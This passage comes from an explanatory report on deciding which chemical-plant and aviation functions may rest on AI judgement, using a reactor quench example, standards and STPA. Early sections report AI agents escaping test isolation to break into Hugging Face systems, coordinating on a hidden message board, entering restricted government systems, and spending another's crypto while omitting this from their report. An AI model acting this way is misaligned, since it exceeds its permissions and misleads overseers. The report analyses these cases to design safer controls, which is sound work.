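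An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone manipulating it. In World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Yi distinguishes being able to make a decision from having permission to make it. Several disclosures in 2026 described agents that acted without permission on real systems. In July, OpenAI models undergoing cyber-security evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model and says that the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking for answers to the benchmark they were taking, and OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. A later Fortune article (2026) described an outside analysis,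 by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, of how the agents had used a secret message board to collaborate on the attack. Agents that communicate in this way can fail together without each making the same mistake independently.

British researchers found similar behaviour in another set of tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real outside systems during cyber tests with permissive settings. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes the results as part of a growing problem of control.

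These tests are weak evidence of how often an agent in a plant would exceed its authority, because the developers were testing hacking ability and had relaxed the usual restrictions. Two other incidents seem more relevant because the tasks were more ordinary. Financiarul.ro's *Un agent OpenAI a intrat fără permisiune într-un sistem al guvernului australian* ("An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system without permission") relays a broadcaster's account of an experimental agent that accessed restricted parts of the system while researching spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent did not access patients' medical records. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an agent that needed test currency for a programming task, found someone else's account and spent from it. Before acting, the agent wrote that the money was effectively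 abandoned and had no real value. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for the owner's permission.

In both cases, the agent bypassed a restriction while pursuing its assigned task. The reactor's agent would be in a similar position if an interlock stopped a batch it had to finish on time. Human operators sometimes bypass interlocks too, and employers deal with this partly by limiting what people can reach. According to Financiarul.ro, the broadcaster compares this with giving an engineer no access to the company's financial files, rather than merely telling the engineer to stay out of them. The Hugging Face incident suggests that software barriers are not always enough. A more robust limit for the reactor would be to have no connection between the agent and the quench valve.

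### A supervisor who may not notice

A common answer to these problems is to have a person supervise the AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Supervision protects people only if the supervisor notices errors in time, and there are long-standing reasons to doubt that supervisors will.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can leave the operator with a job that nobody can do. In studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner in an emergency, when the plant is behaving unusually and needs better control than normal. Taking over well also requires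 an up-to-date picture of the process, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If residue gradually insulated the walls of a reactor held at 80 °C, the control loop would open the cooling valve further and further while the thermometer reading stayed the same.

Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, so these difficulties affect bounded controllers too. But one of her points is especially important for judgement-optimised AI. If a computer makes a decision because human judgement is not good enough, the human supervisor has no good basis for accepting or rejecting it. A supervisor also cannot check in real time whether a fast conventional computer is following its rules, but engineers can check those rules before anyone depends on them.

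In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch an AI agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

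Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing the agent fail visibly may have helped briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This comparison involves few people, but it fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

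Small programming tasks differ greatly from plant operation. Control-room operators have specialised training, but they see faults much less often than these participants did, which makes it harder to stay alert. If the reactor's operator caught 39% of the quenches the agent missed, the agent could be allowed to fail on about one demand in 121 instead of one in 200. That is a real improvement, but it would not make an unreliable agent acceptable.

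Medical experiments also show that expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians could choose whether to use the model.

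Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, and in the mammogram study 12 of the 40 suggestions after the opening set were wrong, so participants may have seen more errors than they would in practice. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning made-up or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. Cardiologists supervising the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

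Supervision probably works best when the supervisor has enough time and a separate source of evidence, such as the patient's scans. Systems can also differ in how much supervision they need, even when they are similarly accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

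People may be unable to supervise a system in a fast emergency. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. The Nuclear Threat Initiative raises a related concern that AI in nuclear weapons systems may shorten the time for decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. At the reactor, an operator might usefully check the agent's batch plan an hour before the batch starts, but probably not its diagnosis during an alarm flood.

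### Finding out why it happened

One argument against AI in critical functions is that preventing a repeat of an accident requires knowing the reason for an action, and that nobody can reliably read the reason from inside a large trained model. After Überlingen, investigators combined data from both aircraft's flight and voice recorders, the Tupolev's TCAS memory, radar tracks and radio recordings into a timeline. The voice recording showed why the Tupolev's commander kept descending, which pointed to the need to settle whether TCAS or the controller had priority. If the reactor's thermometer trip failed, investigators could similarly compare the recorded temperature with the threshold.

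The incident with the borrowed test currency shows how an investigation can go wrong. According to Tom's Guide, the agent spent it on 26 June, but OpenAI did not discover this until 25 September. The agent's final report on the task left out where the money had come from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the term "observability debt" for cases in which the record lacks the links between steps that a diagnosis depends on. In the World Economic Forum article, Yi proposes that AI in aircraft should record the information it received, the alternatives it considered and why it chose one, and that investigators should be able to reconstruct any handover.

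Better records address much of this argument, and a language model may leave more of them than a person does. A voice recorder captures a pilot's reasons only if the pilot says them aloud, while the agent that spent the test currency had written its reasons down. Investigators can also rerun the same version of a model on the same inputs, then change one input at a time to see which of them affected the decision, which they cannot do with a human operator. This works only if someone has kept the exact version, all the inputs and any random numbers the model used. Even then, the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its action.

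Investigators also need access to the relevant period. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This access depends on the company rather than the type of system, which is a reason to agree the terms of an investigation before putting any complex system into service.

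### Human operators, written rules and the cost of waiting

Critics of these arguments often point out that regulators license pilots and plant operators without proof of how they will behave. Candidates pass exams and practise under supervision, but nobody tests a control-room operator on 598 simulated overheating events. Demanding so much more evidence from AI may therefore seem unfair. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) even describes human variability as an indispensable asset, without which few of the field's usual solutions would work.

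This reply is strong for jobs that people do now, such as supervising the reactor's batches. It is much weaker for the quench, where the alternative to the agent is a thermometer. The comparison with licensing also depends on how well an exam predicts behaviour elsewhere. Examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform, and they can assume much ordinary understanding that the exam does not test. A language model could pass the same exam and still make mistakes that no qualified operator would make.

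Bounded systems also have the weaknesses of the people who wrote their rules. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that all work as specified. Suppose the reactor's owner adopts a new recipe that runs away at 95 °C instead of 110 °C, and nobody changes the trip's threshold. The trip would follow its specification and might act too late, while an agent that had read the new recipe might notice the mismatch.

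That is an advantage of judgement, but the agent does not need control of the quench to provide it. The agent could report the mismatch to an engineer, who could correct the threshold. Written rules also make such omissions easier to find, because a reviewer can compare the threshold with the recipe. Nobody can examine a trained model in the same way to see which situations it will mishandle.

The moral objection to constraint is that refusing a better system also causes deaths. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. If AI advice prevented even a tenth of those cases, each year of delay would mean more than 50,000 avoidable deaths and permanent disabilities. Anyone who insists on waiting for proof should count this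 harm as well as the harm AI might cause.

However, a better system can prevent only the harm that the present one fails to prevent. If the reactor's thermometer trip just meets its target, replacing it with a perfect agent would prevent one accident every 100,000 years. Replacing it with an agent that failed on one demand in 20 would cause nine more accidents in the same period. The harm done by waiting is therefore a strong reason to consider AI where people currently make many serious mistakes, as in medical diagnosis, but a weak one where a simple device already works well.

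### What a much more capable model would change

AI may become more reliable as it becomes more capable, which would weaken some of these arguments. The argument from irreversible errors depends partly on AI being too unreliable, or too poorly understood, for a function that allows few failures. A sufficiently reliable model would remove the first concern, and research into how models work might remove the second. The owner would still need evidence that the model was reliable enough, which testing alone cannot provide for the strictest targets. A more capable model might also be better at telling an instruction from a sentence in a document, but people trying to manipulate it would have better tools too.

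Greater capability would do little to improve coordination or prevent shared failures. A brilliant manoeuvre can still cause a collision if the other crew does not expect it, so even an excellent AI pilot would have to follow the same rule as other pilots. If one model became clearly better than its competitors, more plants would probably use it, and a single fault in it would affect more of them.

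The argument about authority could become stronger as models become more capable, because getting around a barrier takes skill. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which a highly capable model played the main part, is consistent with this, though one incident cannot establish a trend. Better training might make future models more likely to respect limits, but a model that can do a task well will not necessarily respect them.

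Supervision would probably become harder as errors became rarer and decisions became more difficult for people to judge. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice. If a model became so good that its supervisor's corrections did more harm than good, the supervisor's limitations would no longer be a reason not to use it, but the owner would have lost a safeguard and would rely more on evidence gathered beforehand. Investigators might get clearer explanations from such a model, but they would still have to check whether the explanations were true.

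## Deciding which functions may rest on judgement

The arguments for constraint are strong for some jobs in a plant and weak for others, so the owner has to decide separately for each function whether to use AI. A function here means one decision, the actions that follow from it, and the harm a mistake could do. "Managing the reactor's temperature" is too broad to be one function because it covers both holding the contents at 80 °C and quenching a runaway reaction.

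The owner should also define a function by what the system can affect, as well as by its assigned job. An agent that diagnoses alarms performs a control function too if its login lets it change valve settings.

### Six questions about each function

The owner can then ask these questions in order:

1. Can anyone specify correct behaviour?
2. How severe is the harm from a mistake, and how fast does it arrive?
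3. Can anyone undo the action?
4. Can something simpler check it?
5. Is there a safe fallback?
6. Does the function need judgement at all?

A specification must be exact enough to check a system against. To test a draft, an engineer could give it to two colleagues along with 50 recorded situations from the plant. If they often disagree about what the system should do, the draft still leaves much of the decision to judgement. A full specification favours a bounded system, but the lack of one does not by itself favour AI, since a person may be able to do the job. Often only part of a function can be specified. For example, nobody can state the best feed rate for every batch, but a chemist can state a rate that no batch should exceed. The owner can then make that maximum a fixed limit and leave the choice below it to judgement.

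The severity and speed of a harm matter most in combination. Severity determines how rarely the function may fail, and so how much evidence the owner needs, while speed determines whether a person can step in. A wrong decision about a corroding pipe could eventually kill someone, but inspectors may have months to review it, so an AI system could reasonably propose the inspection schedule. A parcel-sorting machine makes mistakes too quickly for anyone to stop them, but they do little harm. When harm would be both severe and fast, as in a runaway reaction, there is a strong reason to use a bounded system.

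The case for letting an agent use judgement is stronger when people can undo its actions, because the owner can then tolerate mistakes and learn from them. An operator can resume a batch that the agent has put on hold, but can't recover one that it has dumped. The owner could therefore let the agent hold batches by itself but require a person's approval to dump one. Reversibility also matters when the agent fails to act, because the effects of a missed quench can be just as permanent as those of an unnecessary one.

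Some decisions are hard to make but easy to check. Choosing a diversion route for an aircraft in bad weather means weighing fuel, runways and passengers' needs, but a simple program can check that the route clears the terrain. Such a check strengthens the case for relying on judgement, because it stops some errors before they do harm. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three ways to protect a system that relies on machine learning: a simpler back-up without AI, a supervisor that restricts the system to safe actions, and several learned systems that vote. It reserves voting for cases where neither of the other two is available. No check covers everything, and the terrain program would not detect that the destination airport had closed.

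To find out whether there is a safe fallback, the owner can ask what would happen if someone switched the system off in the middle of its task. If conventional controls or an operator could take over safely, that favours letting the function rest on judgement. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that operators set performance thresholds for doing so. However, staff who have not run a batch by hand for five years may not be able to take over safely. If nothing can take over, switching the system off is dangerous, which favours a simple and very reliable system.

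The last question is whether the function needs judgement at all, because it may only seem to. For example, an automatic warehouse cart that moves at walking pace can stop for any object in its path, so it does not need to tell people from stacks of boxes. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they pursue AI. The question comes last because the earlier answers can change the function. Once the owner has added limits and a check, a conventional controller may be able to do what remains. If so, the owner should choose the bounded system whatever the other answers were.

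The answers will sometimes conflict, and adding them into one score would hide this. If a function needs judgement and has both a reliable check and a fallback, the system can act within limits. If it has no automatic check but people have time to think, the system can advise them. If the harm is severe, fast and permanent, and there is no specification, check or fallback, neither kind of system is acceptable. The owner then has to change the operation, perhaps by using a smaller vessel that heats up more slowly.

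### Four sets of published criteria

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, generally favours judgement over rules. It says that rules make the most sense when errors are serious enough to make predictability critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. A safety function in a chemical plant can easily meet all three conditions, so a fixed rule for the reactor's quench is compatible with this general preference. The constitution also says that it is written for general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

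Askell and colleagues give another reason to be sparing with rules. They believe that training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more widely. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the user, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. This is a reason to be careful about training rules into a model, but it does not apply to external limits such as a mechanical stop on a feed valve, which restricts what the agent can do without changing how it makes decisions.

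The joint guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners issued in December 2025 is much stricter about language models. It advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), because they may be unreliable and can make up plausible but false information.

The guidance also lists typical uses of AI by plant layer, using a scheme called the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models that learn from plant data typically operate at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from the plant. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models, including to keep equipment in a known safe state. The plant layer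 is only a rough guide to danger, however, because a model on the business network could also cause an accident by setting maintenance intervals too long.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of how AI and people share work. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person, and at level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August.

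EASA's levels do not measure how severe the consequences of an error could be. A level 1 assistant that gave a pilot the wrong altitude could contribute to a crash, while a level 3 system that miscounted birds near an airfield might do little harm. EASA addresses severity separately by asking for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

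The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report sorts uses of AI by how directly they can affect a safety function. The table gives an example of each usage level at the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions | Agent triggers the quench |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make its decisions | Agent looks for faults in the trip's thermometer |
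| B1 | Helps develop a function that makes automatic decisions | AI tool writes the trip's software |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automatic decisions | AI tool suggests test cases for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Agent's choices change how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Agent drafts the shift report |

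ISO/IEC combine these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate methods for Class III were known when the report came out. The exception is level D, where existing standards are enough because the AI has no effect on the safety function. ISO/IEC expect most deep learning models to fall in Class II or III. A small collision-avoidance network with a few physical inputs could plausibly be in Class II, but a large language model probably belongs in Class III.

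The boundary between levels C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen in port. If hydrogen leaks into a closed compartment, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will build up, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown closes the valves when the concentration reaches the lowest level at which hydrogen can burn, whatever the AI forecasts. The researchers tested the forecasts on data from hydrogen releases in a confined channel because they knew of no open dataset from a ship.

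Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D because the shutdown works independently, but level C seems to fit better. The forecasts are meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, which would change the demands on the safety system, and ISO/IEC give such a change as an example of level C. Falsely reassuring forecasts could also lead operators to wait, so that the shutdown would have to act more often. Because the shutdown is independent, the design is still much safer than one in which the AI controlled the valves.

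Future requirements may settle such cases, but TS 22440, the successor to the ISO/IEC report, is not finished. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used in development. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC standards listing. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. An owner can use the 2024 classification as guidance, but a supplier who claims to comply with TS 22440 can only be referring to a draft.

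All four sets of criteria support a fixed rule, or at least much stronger evidence, where an error would be severe and AI would control the action directly. They disagree more about other cases. Anthropic favours judgement unless there is a reason for a rule, whereas CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to justify using AI at all. The two agencies are also wary of AI controlling equipment without a person involved, while EASA is preparing guidance for operations with no person present. ISO/IEC's objection to language models in safety functions would no longer apply if someone found adequate methods, but an operator following the joint guidance would also want evidence that the models no longer made things up. Some of these differences arise because a general assistant, a water plant and an aircraft have different fallbacks, so owners should not treat a level in one scheme as equivalent to a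 level in another.

### Road driving and the careful, competent driver

Road driving is hard to allocate. A mistake can kill within seconds and cannot be undone, which favours a bounded system. But driving also requires judgement, whether a person or a computer does it, because there is no full specification of good driving. Stopping for every obstacle, as the warehouse cart does, would not work at 50 km/h, since a car that braked for every drifting plastic bag would cause collisions.

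British law deals with this by setting a standard. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare principles for assessing self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes the roads safer overall. Consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The UK Government expects secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

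In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained when a standard is cheaper than a rule. He distinguished the two mainly by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide afterwards what a standard required. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because drivers have to work out what they require and courts have to decide each case. A rule is therefore usually cheaper for situations that come up often, and a standard for situations that are rare or very varied.

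If a rule takes W more hours to write than a standard and saves s hours each time someone uses it, it breaks even after W/s uses. Suppose an engineer needs 40 extra hours to write and check a rule for diagnosing one pattern of alarms at the reactor, and the rule saves an operator half an hour each time. It breaks even after 80 uses, which takes about a year and a half if the pattern appears weekly, but 80 years if it appears once a year.

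Traffic law mostly fits this account, with fixed rules for red lights and speed limits and a general duty of care for everything else. With automation, a situation that one driver meets once in a lifetime may come up every week across a large fleet. A regulator's decision about how a car should have behaved in that situation can then apply to every car with the same software, so rules should replace more of the general duty over time. But some rules, such as a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, remain impossible to write however often cars would use them.

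"Careful and competent" is also not a specification that an engineer can check software against directly, though it guides the official who decides whether to authorise a vehicle. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK Government's consultation on the draft principles, found no clear definition in the responses to an earlier call for evidence. It instead proposes principles on five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Another principle would require vehicles to stay within the limits of their authorisation. A designer can enforce part of that requirement with a fixed boundary on a map, even if the driving inside the boundary depends on judgement.

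Choosing a particular kind of driver as the benchmark can also make a standard more concrete. According to the UK Government, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering this for lane-keeping systems. The benchmark would be a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

In an earlier consultation on the British standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that vehicles could meet this one. The government argues that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It proposes to require equivalence to careful and competent drivers, partly to match a planned United Nations regulation and partly to avoid delaying the safety benefits.

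The weakest step in the government's argument is the assumption that if each vehicle shows the right behaviours, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. A vehicle could perform well on all five behaviours and still fail in rare situations that no assessor tried. The Act partly remedies this by requiring the Secretary of State to assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year. The assessment would show whether the fleet was crashing too often, but only after some of the crashes had happened.

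### Allocating the reactor's three jobs

Answering the six questions leads to a different allocation for each of the three jobs the reactor's owner is considering for the agent. For batch supervision, the table covers the choice of set-points, such as the feed rate and the temperature that the control loop holds.

| Question | Emergency quench | Alarm diagnosis | Batch set-points |
|---|---|---|---|
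| Can anyone specify correct behaviour? | Yes, with a temperature threshold | No | Only the outer limits |
| How severe and fast is the harm? | An accident within minutes | Depends on what the operator does | Usually a spoiled batch, but possibly overheating |
| Can anyone undo the action? | No | Yes, until the operator acts on it | Usually |
| Can something simpler check it? | Not reliably in time | Partly, against the instruments | Yes, against the limits |
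| Is there a safe fallback? | No, if the relief valve has failed | The operator's own diagnosis | The last approved recipe |
| Does it need judgement? | No | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Allocation | Bounded trip | Agent advises | Agent decides within limits |

A thermometer with a fixed threshold triggers the quench. This rule is worth writing even though the cooling fails only once in five years, because the rule is very simple and mistakes are expensive. An agent that failed on one demand in 20 would cause nine more accidents in 100,000 years than a thermometer trip that just met its target. The cooling would fail 20,000 times in that period, so the agent would cause an extra 0.00045 accidents per cooling failure. If an accident costs £500 million, the expected extra cost is £225,000 each time the cooling fails. A trip that cost less than this to specify, install and test would pay for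 itself at the first cooling failure.

If the agent notices early signs of trouble, it can warn the operator, who has a button that releases the quench manually.

Alarm diagnosis is advisory. The agent should give the most likely cause and a reading that would confirm it. For example, if it suspects that the cooling pump has stopped, it can direct the operator to the flow meter, which should show little water. Checking one meter is much faster than checking 30 alarms. The agent must not be able to silence or hide alarms, because hiding the true cause would be an action, not advice. For patterns that appear every week, the owner can write fixed rules and use the agent for the rest.

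A language model in the control room would be closer to the equipment than usual, since CISA and ASD's ACSC say such models typically operate on business networks. The owner could run the agent outside the control network and send it a copy of the alarm data, because the two agencies prefer designs that push data out without giving the AI lasting access to that network. The agent would probably still be at ISO/IEC's level C, because good or bad advice can change whether the reactor overheats. The owner should therefore take no credit for good advice when setting the trip's target, and should count bad advice as a possible cause of demands on the trip.

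The agent acts only when it chooses batch set-points, and the risk depends on how good the limits on those set-points are. If no permitted combination can overheat the reactor while the cooling works, or make it heat up too fast for the trip when the cooling fails, the agent has no effect on the safety function. The owner could then make a reasonable case for level D. A conventional controller would have to enforce the limits, because instructing the agent to stay within them would not be reliable enough.

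If the owner can't show this, the agent belongs at level C, where ISO/IEC know of no adequate methods for Class III technology. An owner who went ahead would go beyond the published guidance and would at least need a trip reliable enough to cope with the agent's mistakes. If those mistakes doubled the demands on the trip, its allowed failure rate would halve to one in 400 demands. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 1,197 tests without a failure, or about 200 hours at ten minutes each. A thermometer trip could plausibly pass, but the result would be valid only if the owner had an upper bound on how often the agent could overheat the reactor.

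## Writing the limits: operating domain, safe range and fallback

The reactor's owner has decided that a thermometer with a fixed threshold will trigger the emergency quench, but still has to choose the threshold. It has to be low enough to leave time for the quench to work before the reactor reaches 110 °C, because by then the accident has already happened. The owner also has to state the conditions in which the threshold is valid, and what the system should do outside them.

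### From a hazard to an unsafe command

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts state a hazard and then invert it to get a requirement. In the *STPA Handbook*, Thomas turns "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" into a requirement that aircraft satisfy them. For the reactor, "contents at 110 °C or above" becomes "the contents must stay below 110 °C". Thomas advises against naming a device at this stage. An owner who wrote "fit a thermometer trip" might never consider a recipe that runs cooler.

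A machine can't carry out "stay below 110 °C" directly, because it can only open and close valves. The analysts therefore draw the control loops, showing who sends which commands and what information comes back, and examine each command. According to Thomas, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows all four for the command that opens the quench valve.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example at the reactor | What the owner has to specify |
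|---|---|---|
| Not giving it causes harm | The trip leaves the valve shut while the contents heat towards 110 °C | The temperature at which the valve opens |
| Giving it causes harm | The trip opens the valve while a worker is loading the vessel through an open hatch | The stages of a batch in which the trip is active |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The trip opens the valve when the contents are already too hot for the quench to save | The time the quench needs |
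| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The trip shuts the valve at the first dip in temperature, with half the cold liquid still in the tank | How long the valve stays open |

Each example includes a context, such as "while a worker is loading the vessel". Thomas insists on this because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. The analysts also record the missed quench even though the relief valve might still prevent the accident, because that valve can fail too. They then look for possible causes of each unsafe command, such as residue on the thermometer, which could make the reading too low. They also consider why a correct command might have no effect, perhaps because the quench valve has jammed.

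Thomas describes the four categories as provably complete, which makes them a good checklist. But the guarantee does not cover the contexts, which people still have to think of. A team that did not know about loading through the hatch would miss that example.

### Stating the operating domain

Suppose the owner's chemists find that a batch heats up by at most 3 °C a minute after the cooling fails. They will have established this only for particular recipes, quantities and feed rates, so those conditions belong in the operating domain and among the outer limits on the agent's set-points.

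An operating domain may not protect anyone if it is written only in the manual. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. They also found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot against the manufacturer's guidance. Dobbe concludes that designers should either make the system able to detect such predictable situations or restrict it to places where its errors can't create a hazard.

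The reactor's controller could enforce much of its operating domain by blocking a batch unless the recipe is on an approved list and the scales under the vessel show a permitted weight. It cannot check that the ingredients are pure. The owner has to ensure purity in another way, such as by testing each delivery in a laboratory, and should record it as an assumption the trip depends on.

### Working out the trip point

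The safe range is the set of physical states from which harm can still be avoided, and its upper edge is below 110 °C. If the cooling fails, the contents heat up at 3 °C a minute and the quench takes 5 minutes to stop the heating, the temperature can rise by 15 °C, so the edge of the safe range is 95 °C. A batch at 100 °C would reach 110 °C in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, before the quench could stop the heating.

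The thermometer may also be wrong by 2 °C in either direction. If it reads low, contents at 95 °C will show as 93 °C, so the trip has to act at that reading:

trip point = limit − (heating rate × time to act) − sensor error

trip point = 110 − (3 × 5) − 2 = 93 °C

This sum has no spare margin, so each figure has to be a true worst case. The 5 minutes must cover everything between the contents reaching a temperature and the quench stopping the reaction, including any delay in the thermometer. If a thick metal sleeve delayed the reading by another minute, the trip point would fall to 90 °C. A cautious owner might subtract a few more degrees anyway. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes an accident in April 1998 in which operators at a New Jersey plant could not control the temperature in a 2,000-gallon batch reactor. The reactor released flammable chemicals into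 the building, and an explosion followed.

A fixed threshold will ruin some batches unnecessarily. At a heating rate of 1 °C a minute, the quench would still work in time from 105 °C, and an operator might well have restored the cooling before then. The trip could avoid this waste by adjusting its threshold to the heating rate, but measuring the rate takes at least two readings, while a fixed threshold needs only one. If each reading can be wrong by 2 °C, a rate calculated from two readings a minute apart can be wrong by 4 °C a minute, which is more than the worst heating rate. Taking the readings ten minutes apart reduces the error to 0.4 °C a minute, but by then a fast-heating batch would be lost.

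Sometimes no workable trip point exists. The recipe that runs away at 95 °C, for example, would need a trip point of 95 − 15 − 2 = 78 °C, but the reactor normally runs at 80 °C, so the trip would quench every batch. As well as correcting the threshold, the owner would have to run the recipe at a lower temperature, install a faster quench or reject the recipe.

### Choosing the fallback

The quench is the fallback for an overheating batch, but the owner also has to decide what happens if the thermometer breaks or the power fails. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes fail-safe systems as designed to fail into a safe state. At the reactor, a spring could open the quench valve whenever the power fails, and the trip could treat a broken thermometer wire as a high temperature. Both choices protect people but cause some spurious trips.

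The safest response also depends on the stage of the batch. Before the reaction starts, shutting the feed valves may be enough. Once it is under way, the ingredients already in the vessel keep reacting after the feed stops, so they need the quench.

A fallback is no use if the original fault disables it too. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson gives the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had predicted that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a smoke-removal system, but a battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so it could not clear the smoke effectively. The reactor would have the same weakness if the quench pump shared a circuit with the cooling pump. Placing the tank above the vessel would avoid this, because the liquid would fall in by gravity.

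### A limit that depends on other drivers

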